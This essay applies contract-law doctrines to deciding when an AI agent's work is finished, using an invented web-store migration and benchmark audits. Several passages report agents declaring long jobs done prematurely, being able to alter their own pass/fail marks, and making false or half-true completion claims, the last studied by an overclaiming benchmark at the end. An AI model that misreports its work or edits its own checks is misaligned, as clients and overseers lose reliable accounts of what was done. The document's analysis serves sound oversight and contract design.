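# What counts as finishing a job when the worker is an AI agent

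## The parties, the job and the legal terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs, filling in web forms and sending messages. Some businesses sell the work of such agents, and many people use agents for their own work. Either way, somebody has to decide whether the job is done. That is easy when everything works or nothing does, but harder when most of the work is right and a little is missing, or when a fault turns up a week after the agent reports success.

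Contract law has long dealt with the same problem with builders, merchants and craftsmen. Substantial performance and perfect tender are competing standards for how good a delivery has to be. Cure is the chance to put a bad delivery right, and acceptance is the point at which the client has taken the work.

### An invented job

In this invented example, a shop wants to replace its old web store with a new one. It hires a provider for $6,000, and the provider's AI agent must move 2,000 product listings to the new store by Friday. The contract contains 12 written requirements.

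The job can go wrong in two ways. In version A, 60 of the listings (3 percent) arrive without photographs, and the repair costs $300, or 5 percent of the price. In version B, all the listings are there but the checkout refuses cards. That repair costs $900, only 15 percent of the price, but the shop cannot take card payments until someone makes it.

The shop is the client, the business that wants the job done. The provider is the business that is legally responsible for the agent's work. The deliverable is what the agent hands over. It may be a file, a code change or a report, but here it is a changed state of a system, the new store. The brief is the set of instructions the agent receives at the start. The 12 requirements are acceptance criteria, the written conditions a deliverable must meet to count as done, and they bind the provider even if nobody copied them into the brief. A rubric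 is a list of criteria for scoring a deliverable. A grader decides whether the criteria are met, and may be a test program, a human expert or another AI model. A completion claim is the agent's report that the migration is complete, and it may be wrong.

### Who owes what to whom

The word "agent" has two senses. In computer science, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective somebody has set. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control, with power to change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that the legal sense fits software only by analogy, because software cannot consent to the relationship and is not deterred by the threat of losing money, which agency law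 uses to discipline people. From here on, "agent" means the software, and a person who acts for another is a "legal agent".

One of their examples also helps separate agency law from contract law. At three in the afternoon, a boss gives an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but does not say how to send it. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. Whether the assistant had authority to spend the $150 is a question of agency law. Contract law covers whether the courier did what it promised, and most questions about finished work are contract questions.

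An AI agent cannot be a party to the shop's contract. The practical reasons, according to *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, are that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. In Britain, there is no serious move to grant AI even limited legal personality, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law*. So if the store is broken on Friday, the shop's claim is against the provider.

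A provider whose AI agent leaves a job unfinished might try to blame the software. Air Canada tried something close to this after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not want to give. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. That dispute was about wrong information rather than an unfinished job, but the excuse would be the same. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a recent California statute bars the excuse more generally. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still raise other defenses, including arguments about causation and the plaintiff's own fault.

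A model law from UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, covers both the formation and the performance of contracts, though it binds nobody until a state enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under the same law, if the provider's agent promised the shop free maintenance for life in its report, the shop could not rely on the promise where the provider could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that. Applying these rules does not require a view on what an AI agent is. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) treats legal status and attribution as separate questions, and argues that existing doctrines already provide for attribution.

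Suppose that instead of using a provider, the shop's owner subscribes to an AI tool, types in the same request and lets the agent run overnight. The owner's contract with the company behind the tool is for access to software. Nobody has promised 2,000 working listings by Friday, so there is no breach if they fail to appear. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to follow those of other software, which disclaim perfect operation.

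*Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc.*, a case about ordinary cloud software in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, shows how little such terms can leave a customer. Marquette prepared a federal grant application with Kuali's software. A bug counted some budget entries twice, which pushed the total over the $3,750,000 maximum, and the funding agency rejected the application. Marquette sued for nearly $4.5 million. In 2022 the court limited Marquette to the remedy in its contract, which was to end the subscription and recover prepaid fees.

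A client's situation depends on what the company promises, not on what it calls the product. A company that offers "your store migrated by Friday for $6,000" has promised a result, so it is a provider, even if it runs the same model the owner could have rented.

Contract law therefore applies directly between the shop and the provider, where there is a promise, a price and a court. It applies only by analogy to someone writing a prompt, or to a researcher who builds a benchmark and must decide whether a store with 60 missing photographs passes. The researcher can borrow a rule about how serious a defect must be before the work fails, but it is harder to borrow a rule that works because the provider stands to lose $6,000, since the agent has no money of its own at risk.

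### Promise, condition, breach and tender

A promise is a commitment to do or not do something, on which the other side may rely. The provider promises to deliver a migrated store, and the shop promises to pay for it. A condition is an event that must happen before a duty becomes due. If the contract requires the shop to pay only once all 12 requirements pass, passing them is both a condition of payment and something the provider has promised.

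The difference shows when things go wrong. Someone who breaks a promise owes compensation. When a condition fails, the other side's duty does not fall due, so a provider could lose the whole price over a defect that costs $300 to fix. Courts are wary of that outcome, and much of the law on nearly finished work exists to avoid it. (English lawyers also use "condition" for a major term of the contract, one whose breach lets the other side end the deal.)

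A breach is any failure, however small, to perform a promise when performance is due. Versions A and B are both breaches if photographs and card payments are among the 12 requirements. A material breach is one serious enough to release the other side from its own duty to perform. Tender means offering the finished performance to the other side, as the provider does when it hands over the store on Friday.

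With those words in place, the four standards are short:

- Substantial performance applies mainly to building and services, and under it work with only minor defects earns the price less compensation for them. The usual illustration is a New York builder who installed pipe of the wrong brand but equal quality, and whose client still had to pay.
- Perfect tender applies to sales of goods and lets a buyer reject a delivery that departs from the contract in any respect. It has exceptions, among them contracts for delivery in installments.
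- Cure is the correction of a defective performance by the party that delivered it. Whether that party has a right to try depends on the kind of contract and often on how much time is left.
- Acceptance is the act, or the silence, by which a client takes a delivery as performance. It is distinct from accepting an offer, which is how a contract comes into being in the first place.

### Goods, services and software

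In the United States, the standard for a delivery depends on whether the client bought goods or services. Sales of goods come under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that states enact in their own versions. *Installation Failure* (Gottlieb, 2015) reported that every state except Louisiana had approved some form of Article 2. Services come under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. According to Gottlieb, a software seller must tender a product free of defects under the UCC but need only substantially perform under the common law. For the shop, that difference could decide whether 60 missing photographs are grounds for refusing the whole delivery.

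The split follows from the scope of Article 2, which covers "transactions in goods" and leaves other contracts to judges. There is also a practical case for being stricter with goods, since a seller can resell rejected toasters. If a client could refuse to pay for a house because of one wrong pipe, the client might get the house for nothing, because the builder cannot take it back. Software fits neither case well, because a provider can easily withdraw custom code but often cannot find another buyer for it.

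The UCC defines goods as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. Many deals mix goods with services, and most courts have applied a "predominant purpose" test to them, under which Article 2 governs the whole deal if it is mainly about goods and none of it if it is mainly about services. Martin found in *Sales 2024 Cases* that courts still use the test frequently.

Courts have applied the test to software with mixed results. Most count a packaged program as a good, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin noted in the Marquette case. They disagree about licenses, under which the customer never gets title to anything. Custom software may count as a service. In *Micro-Managers v. Gregory* (1988), a Wisconsin appeals court treated it as one because nearly all the cost was labor and the contract's language suggested a service.

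Marquette's cloud subscription was harder to classify. Kuali kept the software on its own servers, and the university used it through a browser. The court thought the nature of Kuali's business suggested goods, since without the software there would be nothing to support. The wording of the contract modestly favored services, and the main objective of the deal could support either reading. The fee of more than $37,000 a year was stronger evidence. Marquette could have had a version of the software for free and lacked only the staff and equipment to run it, so the fee had to be for services. The UCC therefore did not apply, and Marquette could not use it to avoid the contract's limits on remedies.

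By that reasoning, the shop's contract is for services. The provider works on the shop's store and sells it nothing movable, and the shop pays the $6,000 for work, even if a machine does most of it. This assumes that a court would treat an agent's running time like the programmers' labor in *Micro-Managers*, which is a reasonable guess. The default standard is then substantial performance, though the parties can write a stricter one into the contract. If the provider had sold the shop a migration program to keep, the packaged-software cases would support treating the transaction as a sale of goods, with perfect tender as the standard.

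In 2022 the bodies behind the UCC approved amendments that soften the all-or-nothing test. They define a "hybrid transaction" as one deal that combines a sale of goods with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or license of other property. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-102*, Article 2 applies if the sale of goods predominates, though other law may still govern aspects unrelated to the sale. If the sale of goods does not predominate, only the Article 2 provisions that relate primarily to the goods apply, and those about the transaction as a whole do not. The parties may agree otherwise, according to the Washington State Legislature's summary of the change.

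Ferdman, Rich and Wayne (2023), in *Mass. Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services*, give the example of an air-conditioning system whose installation costs more than the equipment. The buyer got none of the UCC's warranties on the equipment under the older test, but gets them under the amendments. If the provider had also sold the shop a barcode scanner, those warranties would cover the scanner, while the common law would still govern the migration.

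The amendments help less with pure agent work, because a hybrid transaction must include a sale of goods, and the definition does not settle whether software is a good. They are also not in force everywhere. *Big Digital Apple*, by McDermott, Nagle and colleagues, reports that New York became the 33rd jurisdiction to enact them and that its version took effect on June 3, 2026. That month, Morgan Lewis' *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2026) still counted several states without them.

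The following sections take their rules on finished work mainly from US law, and use English, German and international sales law where the differences are instructive. English law on cloud software is close to the Marquette decision. Cook reports in *SaaS passes “the Ronseal test”* that the Commercial Court, in *Kompaktwerk v LivePerson* (2024), treated time-limited or renewable cloud software as a service. The ruling concerned the Commercial Agents Regulations, which are specialized, but SCL's *The return of the great SaaS debate* predicts that the view will spread. German law has a separate type of contract for work that promises a result, which suits the shop's bargain well. Under the UN convention on international sales of goods, which has no perfect tender rule, a buyer can generally end the contract over defective goods only when the breach is fundamental.

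## Writing down what counts as done

Before the agent starts copying listings, the shop and the provider have to decide what they are promising each other. The provider may guarantee a working store or only careful work. Some of the 12 requirements may matter so much that the whole price depends on them, while a failure in the others only entitles the shop to compensation. They also have to decide who judges a requirement such as "the home page should look good". If the contract leaves these points open, a court will settle them afterwards, possibly in a way neither side expected.

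### A result or careful work

A provider can promise that the shop will have 2,000 working listings on Friday, or only that it will work carefully toward that. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, define both kinds of duty. As reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, they require a party that owes a specific result to achieve it, and a party that owes best efforts to do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances.

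Suppose the new checkout refuses cards and nobody knows why. If the provider promised a working checkout, the shop only has to show that cards do not work. If the provider promised careful work, the shop has to show carelessness, for example that the provider handed over the store without trying a test purchase.

This distinction is important in French law. A carrier's duty to deliver a parcel is an *obligation de résultat* (obligation of result). If the parcel does not arrive, the carrier is liable unless it can show that the cause was an outside event it could neither foresee nor prevent. A doctor's duty to a patient is usually an *obligation de moyens* (obligation of means), so a patient who does not recover has to prove that the doctor was at fault.

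Under English law, section 13 of the *Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982* adds a default term to service contracts that requires a supplier acting in the course of business to use reasonable care and skill. The parties can promise more. A supplier that also promises 2,000 listings by Friday breaches the contract if it doesn't deliver them, even if it took reasonable care.

The UNIDROIT Principles, as set out by UNILEX, list four factors for deciding which duty the parties meant when a contract is unclear: the wording, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence the performance. The shop's fixed-price migration is a promise of a result under these factors, since copying listings is routine work. The shop has some influence because it holds the passwords and the old data, but it can hand those over on the first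 day.

Suppose the shop hires the same provider to have an agent raise its sales by 10 percent. Success depends on shoppers, competitors and the shop's own prices, so a sensible provider would promise only effort or charge much more. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, lists clearance from antitrust authorities as another case for a best-efforts duty, because nobody can be sure of success when the parties sign. A promise of effort also suits open-ended research and hunting for a fault that nobody understands, while file conversion, data entry and bookings suit a promise of a result.

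Promising effort is awkward when a machine does the work. Nine hours of running time is poor evidence of care, since running an agent costs little and it may repeat the same steps without making progress. The "reasonable person of the same kind" is presumably another provider, so a court would look at how this provider chose its agent, instructed it and checked its work. How much checking a careful provider must do is an open question.

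A standard of effort is even less useful in a prompt, because "do your best" gives the agent no way to tell when to stop. Anthropic's *long running Claude*, a guide to scientific work with the company's Claude models, says it is crucial that an agent working alone can tell whether it is making progress. The agent might have a measurable objective, a set of tests or an existing program to compare its results with. An open-ended job may therefore need a promise of effort in the contract and a measurable target in the prompt.

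### Conditions and ordinary promises

A client who wants a requirement met exactly can make it an express condition, which means the contract makes a duty depend on it. In the leading New York case, the brokerage Oppenheimer agreed in December 1986 to sublet a floor to another tenant in its building. There would be no sublease "unless and until" Oppenheimer delivered the landlord's written consent to certain building work by February 25, 1987. According to PastPaperHero's *Oppenheimer & Co. v. Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co.*, a student summary, Oppenheimer's lawyer told the other side on the last day that the landlord had consented, but the written consent arrived only on March 20. The other tenant had pulled out the day after the deadline.

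A jury found that Oppenheimer had substantially performed and awarded it $1.2 million. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but an appeals court reinstated the award in an order that appears in Cetient's *Oppenheimer & Co. v. Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co.* In 1995 New York's highest court reversed that decision, and Oppenheimer got nothing. The court held that substantial performance can excuse a small defect in keeping a promise, but cannot replace an express condition that never occurred.

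The court took its reasoning from Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts, in a passage that New York Appellate Digest (2013) reproduces. A court must generally enforce an express condition, even if the outcome is harsh, because the parties chose it. But if the law supplied the condition, judges can shape it to avoid hardship. The usual rule that a builder must do the work before the client has to pay is supplied by law, so courts can accept work that is nearly complete.

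Wording decides most of these cases. In *MHR Capital Partners LP v Presstek, Inc.* (2009), Judge Graffeo wrote that "if", "unless" and "until" unmistakably signal a condition. The purchase of a printing supplier for about $44 million in cash and stock depended on the supplier's bank signing a consent form by a set date. On that date, the bank faxed a letter that consented to the deal but left out two of the form's commitments. The buyer could therefore withdraw, and a creditor of the supplier lost its $14 million claim.

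A deadline may be only a promise if the contract has no wording that makes it a condition. In a dispute over an $81 million mortgage loan, the contract gave the loan's servicer three business days to ask the seller to correct a breach. A trial court found that the request had come two to four weeks late, treated the deadline as a condition and threw out the claim. In *Bank of New York Mellon Trust v. Morgan Stanley Mortgage*, Judge Raggi (2016) found no such wording. Her court therefore treated the deadline as a promise, for which substantial performance could be enough, and revived the claim. One of the three judges dissented, which shows that even specialists can read the same clause differently.

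The shop could make a working checkout a condition of payment by writing, "The shop will pay the $6,000 only if the new checkout accepts a card payment by 5 p.m. on Friday." It could make the photographs a promise by writing, "The provider will transfer all product photographs." In version B, where the checkout refuses cards, the condition is not met and the shop does not owe the $6,000. In version A, where 60 listings lack photographs, the provider has broken its promise, and the shop owes the $6,000 minus compensation for the missing photographs.

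The rule has two exceptions. The Oppenheimer court said that a condition could be excused if enforcing it would cause a "disproportionate forfeiture", a loss out of proportion to the importance of the condition, though it found none in that case. A provider that has already moved 97 percent of a store intact would have a better argument than Oppenheimer did. Graffeo notes that a party also cannot rely on the failure of a condition if it prevented the condition from being met. If the shop never hands over the password for its payment account, it cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the checkout does not take cards.

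A provider can also protect itself by promising less. FindLaw's extract from the legal encyclopedia *Am Jur 2d* cites a case in which a software developer had promised a beta version, an early release for testing. The evidence supported a finding that he had performed in full even though the program contained a bug.

People who build graders face a similar choice between pass-or-fail criteria and criteria that only add to a score. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which one agent built software and another checked it. Each criterion had a minimum score, and the work failed if it fell below any of them. Formally, this resembles a contract made up entirely of express conditions, but the consequences of failure were much milder because the building agent received a list of faults and tried again. A grader can reasonably be harsher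 than a contract when failure only leads to another attempt.

### The client's taste

Some contracts require that the work satisfy the client. A client could abuse such a clause to avoid paying for good work, but ignoring it would deprive a client who does care about appearance of what the contract promised. Under section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of United States common law, courts prefer to read the clause as requiring work that would satisfy a reasonable person in the client's position, if it is practicable to decide that.

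Law students study this question through a case about a factory wall. General Motors was expanding a Chevrolet plant in Indiana, and a subcontractor called Morin put up the aluminum siding. The contract gave the owner's representative the final decision on "artistic effect" and let the owner alone decide whether the work was acceptable. The representative rejected the siding because its finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The main contractor tore it off, hired someone else to replace it and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

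Morin won. Judge Posner (1983) wrote in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* that when the issue is commercial quality or mechanical usefulness, the test is whether a reasonable client would have been satisfied. When the issue is personal taste, the client only has to be honestly dissatisfied. Someone who commissions a portrait may reject it because he does not like it, even if a panel of connoisseurs would, but the manager of a steel plant may not reject pig iron for its shape. The siding was closer to the pig iron because it was unpainted metal on a factory, and the trade itself defines that finish as non-uniform. There was also evidence that the replacement siding, which General Motors approved, had the same stripes.

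Posner was trying to work out what the two companies would have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute, not to protect a weak party from a strong one. He reasoned that a subcontractor would have charged more to take on the risk of having its work rejected for lacking an unattainable finish, and that General Motors had little reason to pay extra for the look of a factory. He admitted that this was conjecture, and added that clear wording would have given General Motors the right to reject the work even unreasonably. Some courts require only good faith, not reasonableness, even for commercial work.

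For the shop, "listings to the owner's satisfaction" would probably mean the satisfaction of a reasonable shop owner, because anyone can check whether a listing has the right price and photograph. A new home page is harder to judge because it has to work and also suit somebody's taste. An owner who wants the final decision should write that the owner alone judges the page's appearance and may reject it for any honest reason. Posner's reasoning implies that the provider would charge more for accepting that term. The increase may be small when an agent does the work, because producing another draft costs far less than rebuilding a wall. A careful provider would still limit the number of drafts.

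A third option for someone grading an agent's designs is to write down their taste. Anthropic found that "is this design beautiful?" was hard for a grader to answer consistently, so the engineer replaced it with four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Originality, for instance, required signs of deliberate choices, so unmodified stock components failed. He gave the criteria to both the building agent and the grader, and showed the grader scored examples so that its judgments would match his own.

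Written criteria turn one person's taste into something close to a reasonable-person test, but not perfectly. The engineer sometimes preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one, even though scores generally rose from round to round. A line in the criteria about "museum quality" also had the side effect of pushing the designs toward a similar look. A contract that copied this approach would need to specify whether the written criteria replace the owner's opinion or only guide it.

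### Criteria the agent can check

An agent works from its brief, so the brief has to state each requirement in a form the agent can use. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains how to use a feature that lets a grader send work back to an agent until it passes. It contrasts a vague criterion, "The data looks good", with a specific one, "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". (A CSV is a plain-text table.) The grader scores each criterion separately, and vague criteria produce erratic scores. A client who cannot think of criteria can give the model a good example of the finished work, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into a rubric.

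Stating the criterion precisely helps the agent as well as the grader. In one experiment, telling agents the exact criterion and the deadline cut failures from 23 to 8 out of 56.

Written criteria usually leave some room for judgment. The sample rubric for a financial model in *Define outcomes* requires growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable". A program can check whether the assumptions are stated, but deciding whether they are reasonable takes the kind of judgment for which section 228 uses a reasonable-person standard.

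One of the shop's 12 requirements might begin like this:

> All product photos should carry over properly.

A version that both sides could check would be longer:

> By 5 p.m. on Friday, the public page for each of the 2,000 product numbers in Monday's export file shows every photograph the file lists for that product, in the same order. A script will load all 2,000 pages and compare the photographs with the originals.

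The export file defines "all." The words "public page" exclude photographs that the agent has uploaded but customers can't see. The test compares photographs with the originals because a script that only looked for an image on each page would approve 2,000 copies of a gray placeholder. In version A, the test would produce a list of 60 product numbers for the provider to repair.

The longer version also makes clear, as the first did not, that a product passes if it never had a photograph and that a blurred photograph may stay blurred. If the shop wants better pictures than before, it has to ask for them. The wording still doesn't settle whether the price depends on the result, so the contract has to make the requirement either a condition or a promise.

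### Lists that start as failures

On a long job, a clear criterion helps little if the agent loses track of it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes agents that worked on an application over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the one before. Late in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

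Anthropic had the first session turn the user's short request into a list of features. For a copy of the company's own chat website, the list had more than 200 entries. One entry was that the "New Chat" button creates a fresh conversation, with five steps for checking it, such as clicking the button and looking for the conversation in the sidebar. Every entry started out marked as failing, so a session could see from the list how much was missing.

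In a later talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) said that each session picked one failing feature from the list, built it and tested it in a browser. The session marked the feature as passing only if the test succeeded. The team stored the list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Tampering was still possible, and the agent that did the work also changed the marks.

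The starting value means that a feature nobody has tested counts as unfinished. The shop could apply the same rule in its contract by attaching a checklist of the 12 requirements, all marked "not yet shown", and requiring the provider to supply evidence for each one.

A long list written at the start can also lock in early mistakes. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that, with hundreds of features on the list, later sessions had to carry out design decisions that had turned out to be wrong. Building contracts address the same weakness with change orders, which let the parties revise the specification and the price during the work. An agent's list needs a similar procedure, in which somebody other than the agent approves the changes.

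### Agreeing on the tests first

In Anthropic's next system, a planning agent first expanded a request of one to four sentences into a broad description of the product. It left out most technical details so that an early error would not spread through everything built on it. Before each stage of work, or sprint, a building agent and a checking agent negotiated what Anthropic calls a "sprint contract".

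The building agent proposed what it would build and how to test it. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the checking agent could object that the plan was too ambitious, or that a test was too weak or missed an unusual case. The two exchanged text files until they agreed, and the building agent wrote no code before then. Afterwards the checking agent used the running application as a person would and graded it against the agreement. The agreement for one sprint, on the level editor of a video game maker, had 27 criteria.

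Anthropic gave this system and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a game maker. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The larger system produced a playable game, with some rough edges, at more than 20 times the cost. This one comparison does not show how much the sprint contracts contributed, because the larger system also had a planner, a separate checker and far more computing time.

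The team soon dropped the sprints. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the building agent could work coherently for more than two hours without them, and the checking agent graded the work only at the end of each round. The checking agent still found gaps, including a record button in a music program that didn't record. Models have improved a great deal since, so the case for negotiating tests stage by stage is probably weaker now for ordinary software, though there is still as much reason to have clear criteria before the final check.

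A sprint contract is a contract only by analogy. Both agents work for the same business, and the client may never see what they agreed. Suppose the shop's provider used such a system, and the two agents settled on 27 tests for the checkout but left out refunds, which are among the shop's 12 requirements. If the store passed all 27 tests, the provider would still be in breach, because the agents' agreement cannot reduce what the provider owes the shop.

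### Proof before payment

The strictest way to write down what counts as done is to make it a mathematical statement and withhold payment until the agent proves it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that does this. The client and the provider sign a contract in a formal language. The agent works inside a closed environment called the Airlock, and before each use of a tool, it must supply a proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

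In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The agent may commit no more than 2,000 euros and may send the passport only to the consulate. Each hotel must be rated at least 7 out of 10. Rating a hotel takes judgment, so when the parties sign, they choose an AI model and a prompt to do it and agree to treat the result as true. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros. To collect it, the agent must prove that the goal is met, and the proof fails if the consulate hasn't granted the visa. Once the bookings and the visa are in place, the proof can succeed, and the Airlock then releases the fee without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

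This is an express condition that no judge can relax. If the shop's contract set the goal at 2,000 listings with photographs by Friday, version A would return the whole $6,000 to the shop for even one missing photograph. The parties could prevent that only by thinking beforehand to write a goal that tolerates some missing photographs. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot repair a contract whose terms are wrong. The proofs also depend on accurate descriptions of what the tools do. If a payment service reports a failed test purchase as successful, the proof will be valid even though the checkout is broken.

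### When the brief is at fault

Sometimes the work is sound and the written criteria are wrong. There is good evidence of how often this happens in SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known benchmark that takes programming tasks from the history of real software projects. An agent reads a description of a change, writes the code and passes if the code satisfies tests the agent has not seen. The public part has 731 tasks, and the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

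OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. After agents investigated these in depth, a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30 percent and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

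Faulty criteria can raise a score as well as lower it. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, only 70 percent are sound, so a model that passes 80.3 percent must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds: tests that are too strict, prompts that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, and prompts that mislead. Versions of all four have come up in contract law, though the legal answers do not always apply to AI agents.

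#### Tests that are too strict

Some tests require the code to be written in a particular way that the prompt never mentioned, so they reject working programs. Under a contract, the client would have to show that the detail was an implied term, which binds the parties even though they did not write it down. English courts imply a term into a particular contract only if the contract would not work without it or the term is so obvious that it goes without saying. An arbitrary choice between two working methods would meet neither condition. If the shop rejected the new store because the agent had named the image files differently from the old ones, and nothing depended on the names, the shop would be in much the same position as General Motors.

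The match is close, but the remedy differs. The provider can sue for its price. When a benchmark wrongly rejects an agent's work, the mistake counts against the model unless somebody audits the test.

#### Prompts that leave things out

Other prompts omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce. OpenAI counts this as a fault only when the agent could not reasonably have inferred the requirement. To decide this, its investigating agents looked at the surrounding code and the project's conventions. Courts treat gaps in a contract similarly, looking at the purpose of the deal and the customs of the trade. The provider must make the checkout charge the price shown on the page even if the shop never wrote that down, but it doesn't have to make prices end in 99 cents unless the shop asked for that.

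Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not say what should happen in every situation, and nearly all contracts are. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for the same reasons. Their example is a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because nobody mentioned the vase. A human worker given the same job would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps in the worker's instructions. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same background.

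Today's agents often infer unstated requirements, so it matters which gaps they can fairly be expected to fill. A court fills a gap in a contract after hearing both sides and asking what they would have wanted, but an agent has to guess in advance. A hidden test may also check for an accidental detail of the original programmer's work that nobody would have agreed to require.

#### Tests that check too little

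A test that covers only part of the requested change can let an incomplete program pass. The two reviews disagreed most about this fault. Engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the investigating agents chose it in 4.1 percent.

Contract law deals with weak tests by keeping the promise separate from the test. Suppose the shop checks 50 of the 2,000 listings, finds nothing wrong, and later discovers 60 without photographs. The provider promised all 2,000, so it is in breach unless the contract made the sample conclusive. A benchmark has tests but no separate promise, so any work that passes counts as done, and implied terms and rules about specifications don't help. The economics of incomplete contracts is more useful here because it predicts that a worker rewarded only for what the client measures will have little reason to attend to the rest.

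#### Prompts that mislead

The last kind of fault is a prompt that points the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests. The closest legal rule comes from *United States v. Spearin*, a 1918 US Supreme Court case. Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, and the government's plans required him to move a sewer first. He moved it as directed, but the plans did not show a dam in a connecting sewer. After heavy rain and a high tide, the relocated sewer burst and flooded the site. The government insisted that Spearin pay for the repairs. The Court held that a builder who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in those plans, even if the contract told him to inspect the site.

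Suppose the shop instructs the provider to copy each photograph from the address in the export file, and 60 of the addresses are wrong. Under the reasoning in *Spearin*, the shop must pay for the $300 repair. It might not have to if it had only asked for 2,000 listings with photographs and left the method to the provider. American courts generally apply the rule to specifications for how to do the work, and much less readily to those that only state the result. Most prompts contain both kinds. The rule also developed in construction cases, and a court might hesitate to extend it to a contract for an agent's services.

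In a benchmark there is no cost to shift, so the nearest equivalent is to leave the faulty task out of the score. Under US government contracts, a builder who sees an obvious contradiction in the plans is expected to ask about it before starting work, and may lose a later claim by staying silent. An agent taking a benchmark usually has nobody to ask, but one working for a real client does, and the brief can tell it to stop and ask when two instructions conflict.

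## When the agent says it has finished

On Friday afternoon the provider's agent sends the shop a message: "Migration complete. All 2,000 listings are live with their photographs." In version A, 60 listings have no photographs. The shop has not looked at the new store yet and has to decide how far to rely on the message.

### What a tender proves

In law, an agent's claim that it has finished is little more than notice of a tender (an offer of performance), which does not prove that the work is right. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer of goods can normally inspect them before paying. A service provider that sues for payment has to prove that it did the work, and its own statement that it finished is weak evidence.

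A false announcement can still add to the provider's liability. The missing photographs are a breach whatever the agent reported. But if the shop relied on the message, shut down the old store that evening and lost sales, it might have a separate claim for misrepresentation, a false statement of fact on which somebody relies. The misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. A careless misrepresentation can also support a claim, although many American courts do not let the parties to a contract sue each other for it when the only harm is financial.

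A literally true statement can still be a misrepresentation. If the agent had checked only 50 listings and reported that it "uploaded 2,000 listings and checked the photographs", a court could treat the sentence as a half-truth, which is a form of misrepresentation. Actively hiding a defect, for example by painting over a crack, also counts, but silence usually doesn't unless the silent party had a duty to speak.

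Fraud is hard to apply here because it depends on what somebody knew, and perhaps nobody at the provider read the message before it went out. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court decided what the owner of a trading program knew by looking at what its programmer knew. That program followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent composes each report afresh, so its makers cannot know beforehand what a report will contain.

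A German rule suits the provider's situation better. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice held that a builder who divides the work among several people must organize it so that he can judge, at handover, whether the building is free of defects. If he does not, and proper organization would have revealed the defect, the client has as long to sue as if the builder had deliberately concealed it. By the same reasoning, a provider that forwards its agents' reports without checking them could not use the fact that nobody knew about the photographs as a defense. It is unclear whether a court would extend the rule from buildings to an AI agent's work.

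### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents' completion claims are true, using a suite of five jobs called OverclaimBench. In each job, an agent must review a set of files and write a one-page brief. The five jobs are auditing the security of a billing service, checking the configuration of a company's infrastructure, deciding whether payments software is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. The jobs are tedious but possible, and the prompt asks the agent to describe the scope of its review.

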